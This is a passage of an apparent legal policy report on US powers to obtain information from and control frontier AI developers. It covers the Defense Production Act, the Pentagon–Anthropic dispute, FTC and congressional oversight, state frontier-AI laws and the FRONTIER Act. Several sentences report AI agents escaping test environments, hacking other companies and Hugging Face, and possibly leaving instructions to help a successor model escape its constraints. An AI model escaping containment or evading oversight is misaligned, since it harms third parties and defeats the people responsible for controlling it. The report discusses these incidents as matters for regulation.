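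### An order to carry out a new test

If BIS ordered the untested developer to run the experiment and report the result, the order's legality would depend on the words "obtain such information" and "require such reports". The government could argue that the President decides what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", and that officials cannot assess an industry's capabilities without knowing what its products can do. It could add that reporting often requires measurement; for example, a factory that has never calculated its maximum output may have to do so to answer a survey.

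Those arguments are probably not enough, because the President's discretion concerns how much information he needs and does not clearly add a power to make people produce experimental results. Congress has been more explicit when it wanted tests. The Clean Air Act lists keeping records, making reports and sampling emissions as separate duties, and the Toxic Substances Control Act has separate sections on testing chemicals and on reporting. Section 705 mentions records and reports but not tests.

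The better reading is that BIS can make a developer gather, count and calculate from what it has, but cannot use section 705 alone to order a substantial new experiment. Some cases will be close. Measuring a cluster's actual speed for an hour is more like checking a meter than doing research, but a biological weapons evaluation may take specialists months, cost a great deal and generate dangerous new information.

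BIS never claimed the wider power, and in 2024 it asked only for the results of tests "that the company has conducted". A dispute might have followed if BIS had required a company that had not used the planned federal testing guidance to provide results based on it. That never happened, and no court or agency has decided the point.

Officials can require new tests more easily when a company needs their permission. In a rule of 15 January, BIS (2026) included independent performance testing in the United States among its conditions for allowing exports of certain advanced chips to China. An exporter can avoid the test by not sending the chips there. A developer needs no licence to train or release a model, so BIS cannot require tests of models in this way.

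### Inspecting weights and entering data centres

The words "premises or property" cover a visit to a data centre. Officials could count the machines, check the network connections and see who guards the doors, because these are all existing facts. If the owner refused entry, officials would normally need a warrant, but it may not be hard to get. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors could get a warrant without suspecting an offence, by showing that they had chosen the site under a neutral general plan. BIS could probably do the same with a plan to visit, for example, every cluster above a certain size.

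The main exception to the warrant requirement is for closely regulated industries, whose owners expect inspections. In the 2015 hotel register case, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. Federal law regulates AI developers much less closely than those businesses, so the exception probably does not apply to them. In a shared data centre, inspectors may need more than the landlord's consent, because the machines in a locked cage may belong to a tenant.

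Model weights are harder to classify. They are valuable property, but Congress wrote the phrase "premises or property" in 1950, and a developer could argue that it covers only physical things. The broader reading is better, because the same sentence also covers records and other writings, and a file of numbers almost certainly fits at least one of these descriptions. But inspecting the file would reveal little beyond how many copies exist, who can open them and whether it matches the one the company described. Nobody can tell from reading hundreds of billions of numbers whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

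Inspectors would have to run the model to learn what it can do. If they brought their own questions and the company's engineers operated the machines, the inspection would amount to a new test that the company had to help carry out. A short demonstration might count as inspection, just as a factory inspector may watch a lathe turning, but weeks of testing on the company's chips probably would not.

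Taking a copy of the weights would go further still, because officials would then have the product itself, ready to use, and not just information about the business, as they would with a copy of a ledger. That resembles requisition, a power the DPA no longer contains. BIS might argue that weights are just another record, since agencies routinely demand copies of documents. No court has considered whether section 705 allows officials to run or copy a model. The better reading is that they may look at the weights and how the company protects them, but need the developer's agreement or authority under another law to run or copy the model.

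## Priority orders and voluntary agreements, and how they differ from questions and money

Under Title I of the DPA, the government can make a company accept an order and fill it before other work. Under section 708, competing companies can cooperate at the government's request with some protection from antitrust law. These powers are separate from section 705, which lets the government demand information, and Title III, which lets it provide funding.

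| Power | What the government gets | Can the company refuse? | Does the government pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Facts and records | No | No |
| Title I | Goods or services ahead of other customers | Only on limited grounds | Yes, under the contract |
| Title III | New or larger capacity | Yes | Yes |
| Section 708 | Cooperation between competitors | Yes | Not under section 708 itself |

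### Orders that a company must put first

The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* sets out the two powers in Title I. The first lets the President give a contract priority over all others if he thinks this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and make any person he finds capable of the work accept the contract. Employment contracts are exempt, so he could not use Title I to make an AI researcher work for the government.

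An agency puts a priority rating on its order, and the company must delay unrated work if it cannot otherwise deliver on time. The company must also pass the rating on to the suppliers it needs for the job. If the Defense Department placed a rated order for computing time, a cloud company might have to make a commercial customer wait, and a chip maker might have to fill the cloud company's order ahead of others. Section 707 bars the company from charging more, or imposing different terms, than it would for a comparable order. It also protects the company if the delayed customer sues.

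The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* sets the rules for rated orders of industrial goods and services. A company may reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Agencies use priority ratings constantly for military supplies and sometimes in civilian emergencies. The Associated Press's examples include the California energy crisis of 2000–01 and the recovery from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico in 2017.

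The second power, allocation, lets the President decide who receives materials, services and facilities, how much, and on what conditions. The government used it in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that the government had barely used the power since.

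To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that he cannot otherwise meet defense needs without serious disruption. The statute requires these findings only for controls on general distribution, so an agency would not need them to put one order for computing time ahead of others, though the President probably would need them to ration AI chips across the market. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes the findings as a condition on all of Title I. H.R. 7688 would limit the use of Title I to declared emergencies.

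Neither power is much use for asking questions. An agency could perhaps place a rated order for a new evaluation with a firm that sells evaluations, which would avoid the doubt about whether section 705 covers new experiments. But the firm would still need access to the model, and a developer that does not sell evaluations of its own models could refuse an order for one.

### Agreements between competitors

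Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or output, and its penalties make company lawyers wary of letting rivals discuss much else. Section 708, as printed in the U.S. Code, allows some cooperation through a supervised process:

1. The President finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He can delegate the rest of the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
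2. The official consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before approaching companies, and obtains the Attorney General's approval.
3. Companies develop the agreement at meetings that the official or a delegate chairs, with antitrust officials present. The government announces each meeting seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose.

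An agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. A participant can use the agreement as a defence in an antitrust case under federal or state law, but must prove that it followed the rules and acted within the agreement's scope. The defence also requires active government supervision, and it fails if the participant acted in order to violate antitrust law.

President Trump used section 708 for munitions in a memorandum of 11 June 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026). He found that limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks might impair the supply of munitions and missiles, and he gave the Secretary of War, the Defense Secretary's new title, the power to arrange agreements. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for the industrial base, said the aim was to let suppliers "essentially collude", according to Breaking Defense's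 *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026). He wanted to bring every maker of solid rocket motors into one room to discuss investment, materials, staffing and certification.

Cadenazzi's phrase exaggerates the protection. The memorandum completed only the President's part of the process, and the Attorney General still had to approve the talks and review any resulting agreement. The memorandum did not order companies to attend, nor did it offer them money.

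### Sharing safety information under section 708

Section 708 could probably protect some sharing of safety information among AI developers. Before 2009, agreements had to serve preparedness programmes and the expansion of productive capacity, but Congress replaced that purpose with "national defense", according to notes to the statute on CustomsMobile. That term covers homeland security and critical infrastructure, so an agreement to exchange warnings about models that help with nerve agents or attacks on power grids would fit it well. An agreement to compare methods for making chatbots more truthful would be harder to justify.

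The munitions memorandum would be a poor basis for such an agreement because its finding does not mention AI, so the President would probably need to make a new finding. The general regulations (eCFR, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950*) also retain the older wording about preparedness and productive capacity, so officials would be safer writing new rules first.

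Some evidence suggests that developers need the protection. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which reports his testimony, supports a July 2026 bill that would protect information sharing and coordinated delays to AI releases when companies act in good faith against listed security risks. Its authors' institute advised on the bill, so they are not neutral.

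Antitrust officials have been sceptical. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning protecting established companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. If so, developers can already share many technical warnings, and section 708 would mainly add certainty. That could still be useful, because a state or a private company can sue despite reassurance from federal officials.

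A joint pause in development carries much more legal risk than a shared warning. Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat a pause as an agreement to restrict output, which courts can find illegal under antitrust law without considering the reasons for it. A section 708 agreement might provide a defence, but the Attorney General would first have to find that a less restrictive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose.

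The procedure is also slow for urgent discoveries. An engineer who finds that a common safeguard has failed cannot wait for seven days of public notice before warning a competitor. Officials could reduce the delay by approving a standing channel in advance, although a federal employee would still have to attend meetings held to carry out the agreement. Participants must keep records of their cooperation and let officials inspect them, so the government would gain some information about the companies that joined.

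### The threat against Anthropic

Anthropic held one of the Defense Department's July 2025 contracts. It relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still barred the department from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts, which would remove both limits.

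On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept the new wording by Friday, 27 February. If it refused, he might invoke the DPA to obtain Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Officials also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of defense work. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was essential to the military and the second that it was unsafe for the military to use.

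The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement. It objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Amodei replied that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Mondaq found serious arguments on both sides, because elected officials and the courts normally oversee the armed forces, while Anthropic had accepted most military uses and objected to only two.

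Anthropic refused on 26 February. That day the Pentagon's spokesman set the deadline at 5:01 p.m. on Friday and threatened to end the contract and make the designation, but did not mention the DPA. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by Friday, and there is no sign that it issued a DPA order against the company.

President Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the supply chain. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal the same day, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. If his description was accurate, the Pentagon may have objected more to Anthropic's control over the limits than to the limits themselves.

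Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts:

- A federal district court in California set aside the designation under the first statute on 27 August. That law requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the court held that this did not describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith.
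- The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second statute by two votes to one on 25 September. That law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that the person's motive did not matter.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the second ruling could reach ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to push updates. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive manipulation. The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but it does not bar other federal agencies from using the model, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The two rulings concern procurement law and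 do not decide what Hegseth could have done under the DPA.

### The same model on new terms, or a different model

Rozenshtein analysed the DPA threat the day after Hegseth made it. Hegseth could have wanted Anthropic either to supply the existing Claude without the two contractual limits or to retrain it to stop refusing certain tasks. Title I applies differently to each demand.

On the first, the government could argue that Claude is the same product whatever the contract says, because its weights do not change. A company may normally refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override that refusal. The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the President set "conditions". Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service it sells and that it offers nobody a version without them. In that case, the ban on giving rated orders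 worse terms than comparable orders would not help the government. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. That advantage depends on a court accepting that the government can use a power to ration supplies to rewrite one company's contract.

Forced retraining is harder to defend. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have also taken the view that the government can require a company to accept orders for things it does not ordinarily make. But Baker argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly, and BIS's rules normally let a company refuse such an order. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, or decide that the First Amendment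 protects training choices as speech.

Rozenshtein compares retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, while the DPA expressly allows some compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic. The September appeals ruling might still help the company, because the majority treated the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the model's design, and on that view removing them would produce a different product. But the ruling concerned another statute and would not bind a court interpreting the DPA.

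In practice, the first demand might have led to the second, because deleting a sentence from the contract would not make Claude do a task that its training made it refuse. Anthropic would probably have obeyed a DPA order under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately asked a court to block it.

### Why the reporting requirement proves less

People cited the 2023 reporting requirement as a precedent for Hegseth's threat because both relied on the DPA and concerned frontier models. The requirement did make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all.

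The precedent does not go much further, because President Biden used section 705, which expressly authorises demands for information. A developer could answer BIS's questions without changing its model, customers or contract terms. The power to demand information does not include the power to change a product, so Hegseth would have needed Title I to change what Anthropic supplied or how the military could use it. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had used the DPA to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considered unsafe.

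## Other American duties to disclose: the FTC, Congress, state laws and pending bills

A frontier developer may also have to answer questions from congressional committees and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Neither the committees nor the FTC have to connect their questions to national defense, but developers have to answer only when asked. Several states have passed laws that require developers to report without being asked, and bills in Congress would create similar duties nationally.

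### Special reports to the Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order a company to file a special report answering written questions about its business, conduct, practices and management. The Commission can require the answers under oath. It does not have to suspect the company of breaking the law, so it mostly uses the power to study industries.

A company that ignores an FTC order can face a daily penalty once a 30-day warning expires. Congress set the penalty at $100 a day in 1914, and inflation adjustments have raised it to about $700, or roughly $250,000 for a year's refusal. A court order to comply is the more serious threat, as with a BIS survey. The FTC cannot publish a company's trade secrets, but it can use the company's answers in a case against it.

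In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Its staff reported a year later that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and that the developers had committed to spend much of that money on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies had also gained shares of revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted on the developers' decisions. BIS might also want these facts about who controls computing capacity for an industrial study.

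The second set of orders, in September 2025, dealt more directly with safety testing. The FTC sent them to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about their companion chatbots, which imitate friends or confidants. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children before and after release, and how they made money from users' attention. BIS would have struggled to justify those questions under the DPA, but the FTC only had to relate them to the companies' business practices.

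Both sets of orders went to fewer than ten companies, which usually lets the FTC avoid the Paperwork Reduction Act's lengthy approval process. If the FTC questioned every frontier developer, it could face the same presumption as BIS and need that approval. The FTC Act also generally covers only companies that operate for profit, so a non-profit laboratory that would have to answer a DPA survey might not have to answer an FTC order.

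On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers across the industry. It is unclear whether the FTC is using section 6(b) or civil investigative demands, which require documents and testimony about a suspected violation. A likely legal theory is deception, because a company that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it may have misled its customers. The FTC has no general power to decide that a model is too dangerous.

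### Questions from Congress

Congressional committees can investigate any subject on which Congress might legislate. With so many AI bills pending, a developer would struggle to argue that its safety record is not such a subject. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) says most committees can subpoena records and testimony and hold a company in contempt, but it thinks their most effective tool is publicity. Some committees can also compel witnesses to give depositions, which are long interviews under oath, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate* (2025).

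Refusing a congressional subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute after the House or Senate votes to refer a case, and it will answer to President Trump until January 2029. Either chamber can instead ask a court to order compliance, which can take months or years.

A committee can demand internal emails and question the engineers who wrote them, so it can learn things that a company's lawyers would leave out of a written answer to BIS. But while section 705 makes it a crime for an official to disclose confidential answers, a committee can publish what it obtains, and the Constitution protects its members from being sued for doing so. A developer that told a committee how it guards its model weights would have to trust the committee to keep that secret.

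Members of Congress in the minority can ask AI developers for information, but they cannot compel an answer or call executives to testify. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats, then in the minority, signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain incidents in which the companies' AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They sent OpenAI 23 questions, due by 24 August, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

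Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, after winning at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats' oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that heads of AI companies should testify under oath, according to Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue.

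The incoming chairs have been less specific about AI safety. Robert Garcia, who will lead the House oversight committee, has put corruption in the administration first. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects promises from late November, most of which concern Nvidia and its chip sales to China. Some incoming chairs have also lobbied against a select committee on AI, because it would take work from their own committees.

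AI companies could still receive subpoenas early. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* warns that if the administration resists demands for documents, investigators may turn to companies, which have more to lose by refusing. A committee interested in a BIS decision about chips, for example, could ask the chip maker for its correspondence with BIS.

### State laws written for frontier AI

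California passed the first American law specifically for frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which its legislature later amended to be closer to California's law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
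| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | To the state's emergency services office within 15 days | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours |
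| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A safety framework is a developer's account of how it decides whether a model is too dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects the model's weights. Under SB 53, a large developer must also send California's emergency services office a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments for models it uses internally, normally every three months. The state can therefore learn about a model before the public can use it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

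California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Some cases in which a model deceives its developer must be reported too. If an agent broke out of a test and hacked another company without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it.

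The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act as first passed would have required developers to report listed incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including some warning signs that appeared before any harm happened. That kind of definition gives officials more useful notice, but it also requires more judgement from the developer, which has to decide whether an odd test result indicates future risk.

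Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 by the time two members of Congress released a federal draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explains that the Illinois bill's main addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, of whether developers follow the rules. California relies mostly on the developer's own account. Tam also describes a narrower Connecticut law, which concentrates on whistleblowers and internal channels for employees to report risks.

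### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day and had taken no further action by early September. Like the DPA bill, it will expire if Congress doesn't enact it before 3 January.

The bill, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations but counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. That would settle a question BIS left open in 2024. Developers' duties increase with their size, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months:

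| Developer | Size | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | A public report on each new model, and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

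A company has to meet both conditions to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but sold almost nothing would remain in the lowest tier. It would have to publish a report only when it released a model, so if it kept its models to itself, the federal government might hear from it only after an incident.

Developers would report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does, counting the theft of weights and the loss of control even if nobody is hurt. It does not define "loss of control", so developers could disagree about whether it includes an agent that leaves its test environment for an hour before engineers shut it down. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, much like the employees and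 outside testers for whom IAPS asked BIS to create a reporting channel in 2024.

An outside compliance auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, even if that framework was weak. For the very large developers, a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit them before officials saw them.

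The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, possibly with new tests, for instance to reproduce a verifier's findings or after a serious incident. The developer would choose and pay the verifier, which might make the verifier reluctant to offend the developer. However, the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules and would let the Under Secretary revoke a licence.

The maximum penalty for most violations would be $1 million a day, so a company that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe $30 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power BIS never claimed under section 705. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, but a court generally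 could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one.

In the sponsors' announcement, published by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but said it still had flaws. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, soon wanted to add rules on containing AI agents. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that he was responding to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

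Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. It would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

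### Rival bills and compulsory government tests

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has given members of Congress. Anthropic based the draft on an earlier framework, which covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. The framework could therefore cover a company with no sales, unlike the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review them regularly and report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

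The largest difference is who could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order first and defend it in court later. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could block a model. This would protect developers from a mistaken or politically motivated order, which Anthropic had reason to fear after its dispute with the Pentagon, but it could delay action in an emergency. Anthropic would be subject to the law it is proposing, so it has a stake in requiring a judge's approval.

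Other bills focus on disclosure. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, introduced in the House by Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make certain developers report to the Secretary of Commerce. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require prompt reports of dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards, among other things, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Her list includes problems that a developer could find before releasing a model.

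Few of these proposals would have the government itself test models. The clearest exception is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, the Energy Department would run an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers could not release such a model without taking part. They would have to hand over the weights, code and training data on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would give officials an express power to obtain and test models, which section 705 probably does not.

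Government testers would not depend on developers for their fees, and they could use classified information about weapons that private firms cannot see. But the department would have to hire scarce specialists and protect copies of several companies' most valuable property in one place. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Crowell & Moring's summary of the proposal does not specify whether developers would have to submit their models. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer want minimum safety standards and a power to intervene when a model fails its tests, according to Politico, as cited in Barrientos's *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath*. Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

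### Whether federal law should displace state law

Congress can pre-empt state law, making it unenforceable on a subject that federal law covers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

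The meaning of "new" is unclear. California could argue that SB 53 isn't new because it has been in force since January 2026. A developer could reply that the bill forbids states to "enforce" such obligations as well as adopt them, which would make little sense if existing laws were exempt. The sponsors intended the clause to cover existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law it targets.

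The original bill could also have ended state rules before the federal ones took effect. It sets no delay for pre-emption, but would give the Under Secretary 180 days to create the incident reporting system and large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, states might have to stop enforcing their incident rules that day, while developers could have nowhere to send a federal report until late August. They would still have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

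Supporters of pre-emption want companies to follow one set of rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued at a debate on 1 December that states could define AI products differently and that the cost would fall hardest on small businesses. He said the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

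His argument about small businesses is stronger against state AI laws in general than against frontier laws. A company that can afford 10^26 operations is rarely small, and the fullest duties in California and New York apply only above $500 million in revenue. The CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 also covers state AI laws of every kind, not only frontier laws. It relies mainly on tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, using the association's own assumptions. Three incident-reporting laws would burden a frontier developer with different forms, deadlines and definitions, which is a nuisance but not an obvious obstacle to building a model.

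Opponents worry that Congress would replace working laws with a weaker one and then fail to update it. The discussion draft of June 2026 would have frozen state frontier laws for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Conservatives objected too, and the Texas Republican Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers predicted that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state measures in court.

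Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who signed the letter, sponsored a state bill that would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report safety incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told Utah's Senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but says that three years is a very long time in AI.

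The administration has also tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that some of them conflict with federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group's argument is strong for executive orders, because a President can tell government lawyers to sue a state, but a court would decide whether the Constitution or a valid federal law overrides the state's rule.

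Trahan's November revision uses a compromise called floor pre-emption, in which federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. States could still go beyond what Congress was able to agree on in one year, but companies would not get the single rulebook they want. The revision could also be hard to apply. If a state required reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that injured someone, its law would be faster than the federal one but narrower in scope. Without the full text, it is unclear whether a court would compare whole laws or each duty separately, or who would make the first decision.

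### What section 705 could still add

A law like the FRONTIER Act would remove the main legal doubts about the 2023 reporting requirement. Officials would not have to justify a public safety rule as a matter of industrial supply, or a permanent reporting duty as part of a study. Outside verifiers could run tests that a developer had never run. The duties would continue if the DPA lapsed, and the penalties would be large enough to matter to a rich company.

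The bill protects some of the information it would collect less explicitly than section 705 does. It would exempt verifiers' reports from public records requests and limit access to incident reports to officials who need them. But it has no equivalent to section 705's criminal penalty for officials who disclose confidential information. A developer might therefore write a more cautious account of an incident for the new Under Secretary than for BIS.

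The FRONTIER Act's largest omission is computing. It would not make the owner of a cluster report its location or size, or make a cloud provider report a customer that rented 50,000 chips. Developers would not have to give notice before a training run either. A large developer would have to register before developing a frontier model, but it would only have to provide names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what it planned to train. The laws in California and New York have the same gap. Under all of them, officials could first learn of a new model from a report about its release, an incident or its internal use.

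The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would help keep smaller companies exempt as computing gets cheaper. But if developers learned to build dangerous models with only 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

BIS could use section 705 to ask about some of what the bill leaves out, especially the size and location of clusters, where its legal case is strongest. The bill's emergency powers would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, but BIS would probably keep its survey power, because a questionnaire does not restrict a model. BIS would still have to check that no other agency already had adequate data. Once developers were reporting incidents and safety assessments to the new Under Secretary, BIS would have little reason to ask for them again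 and could limit its surveys to machines, customers and training plans.

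## The European Union's powers, and what other governments have

Much of what the FRONTIER Act would create is already law in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these companies through its AI Office. The office's officials do not have to connect their questions to defense or industrial supply, and their powers have no expiry date.

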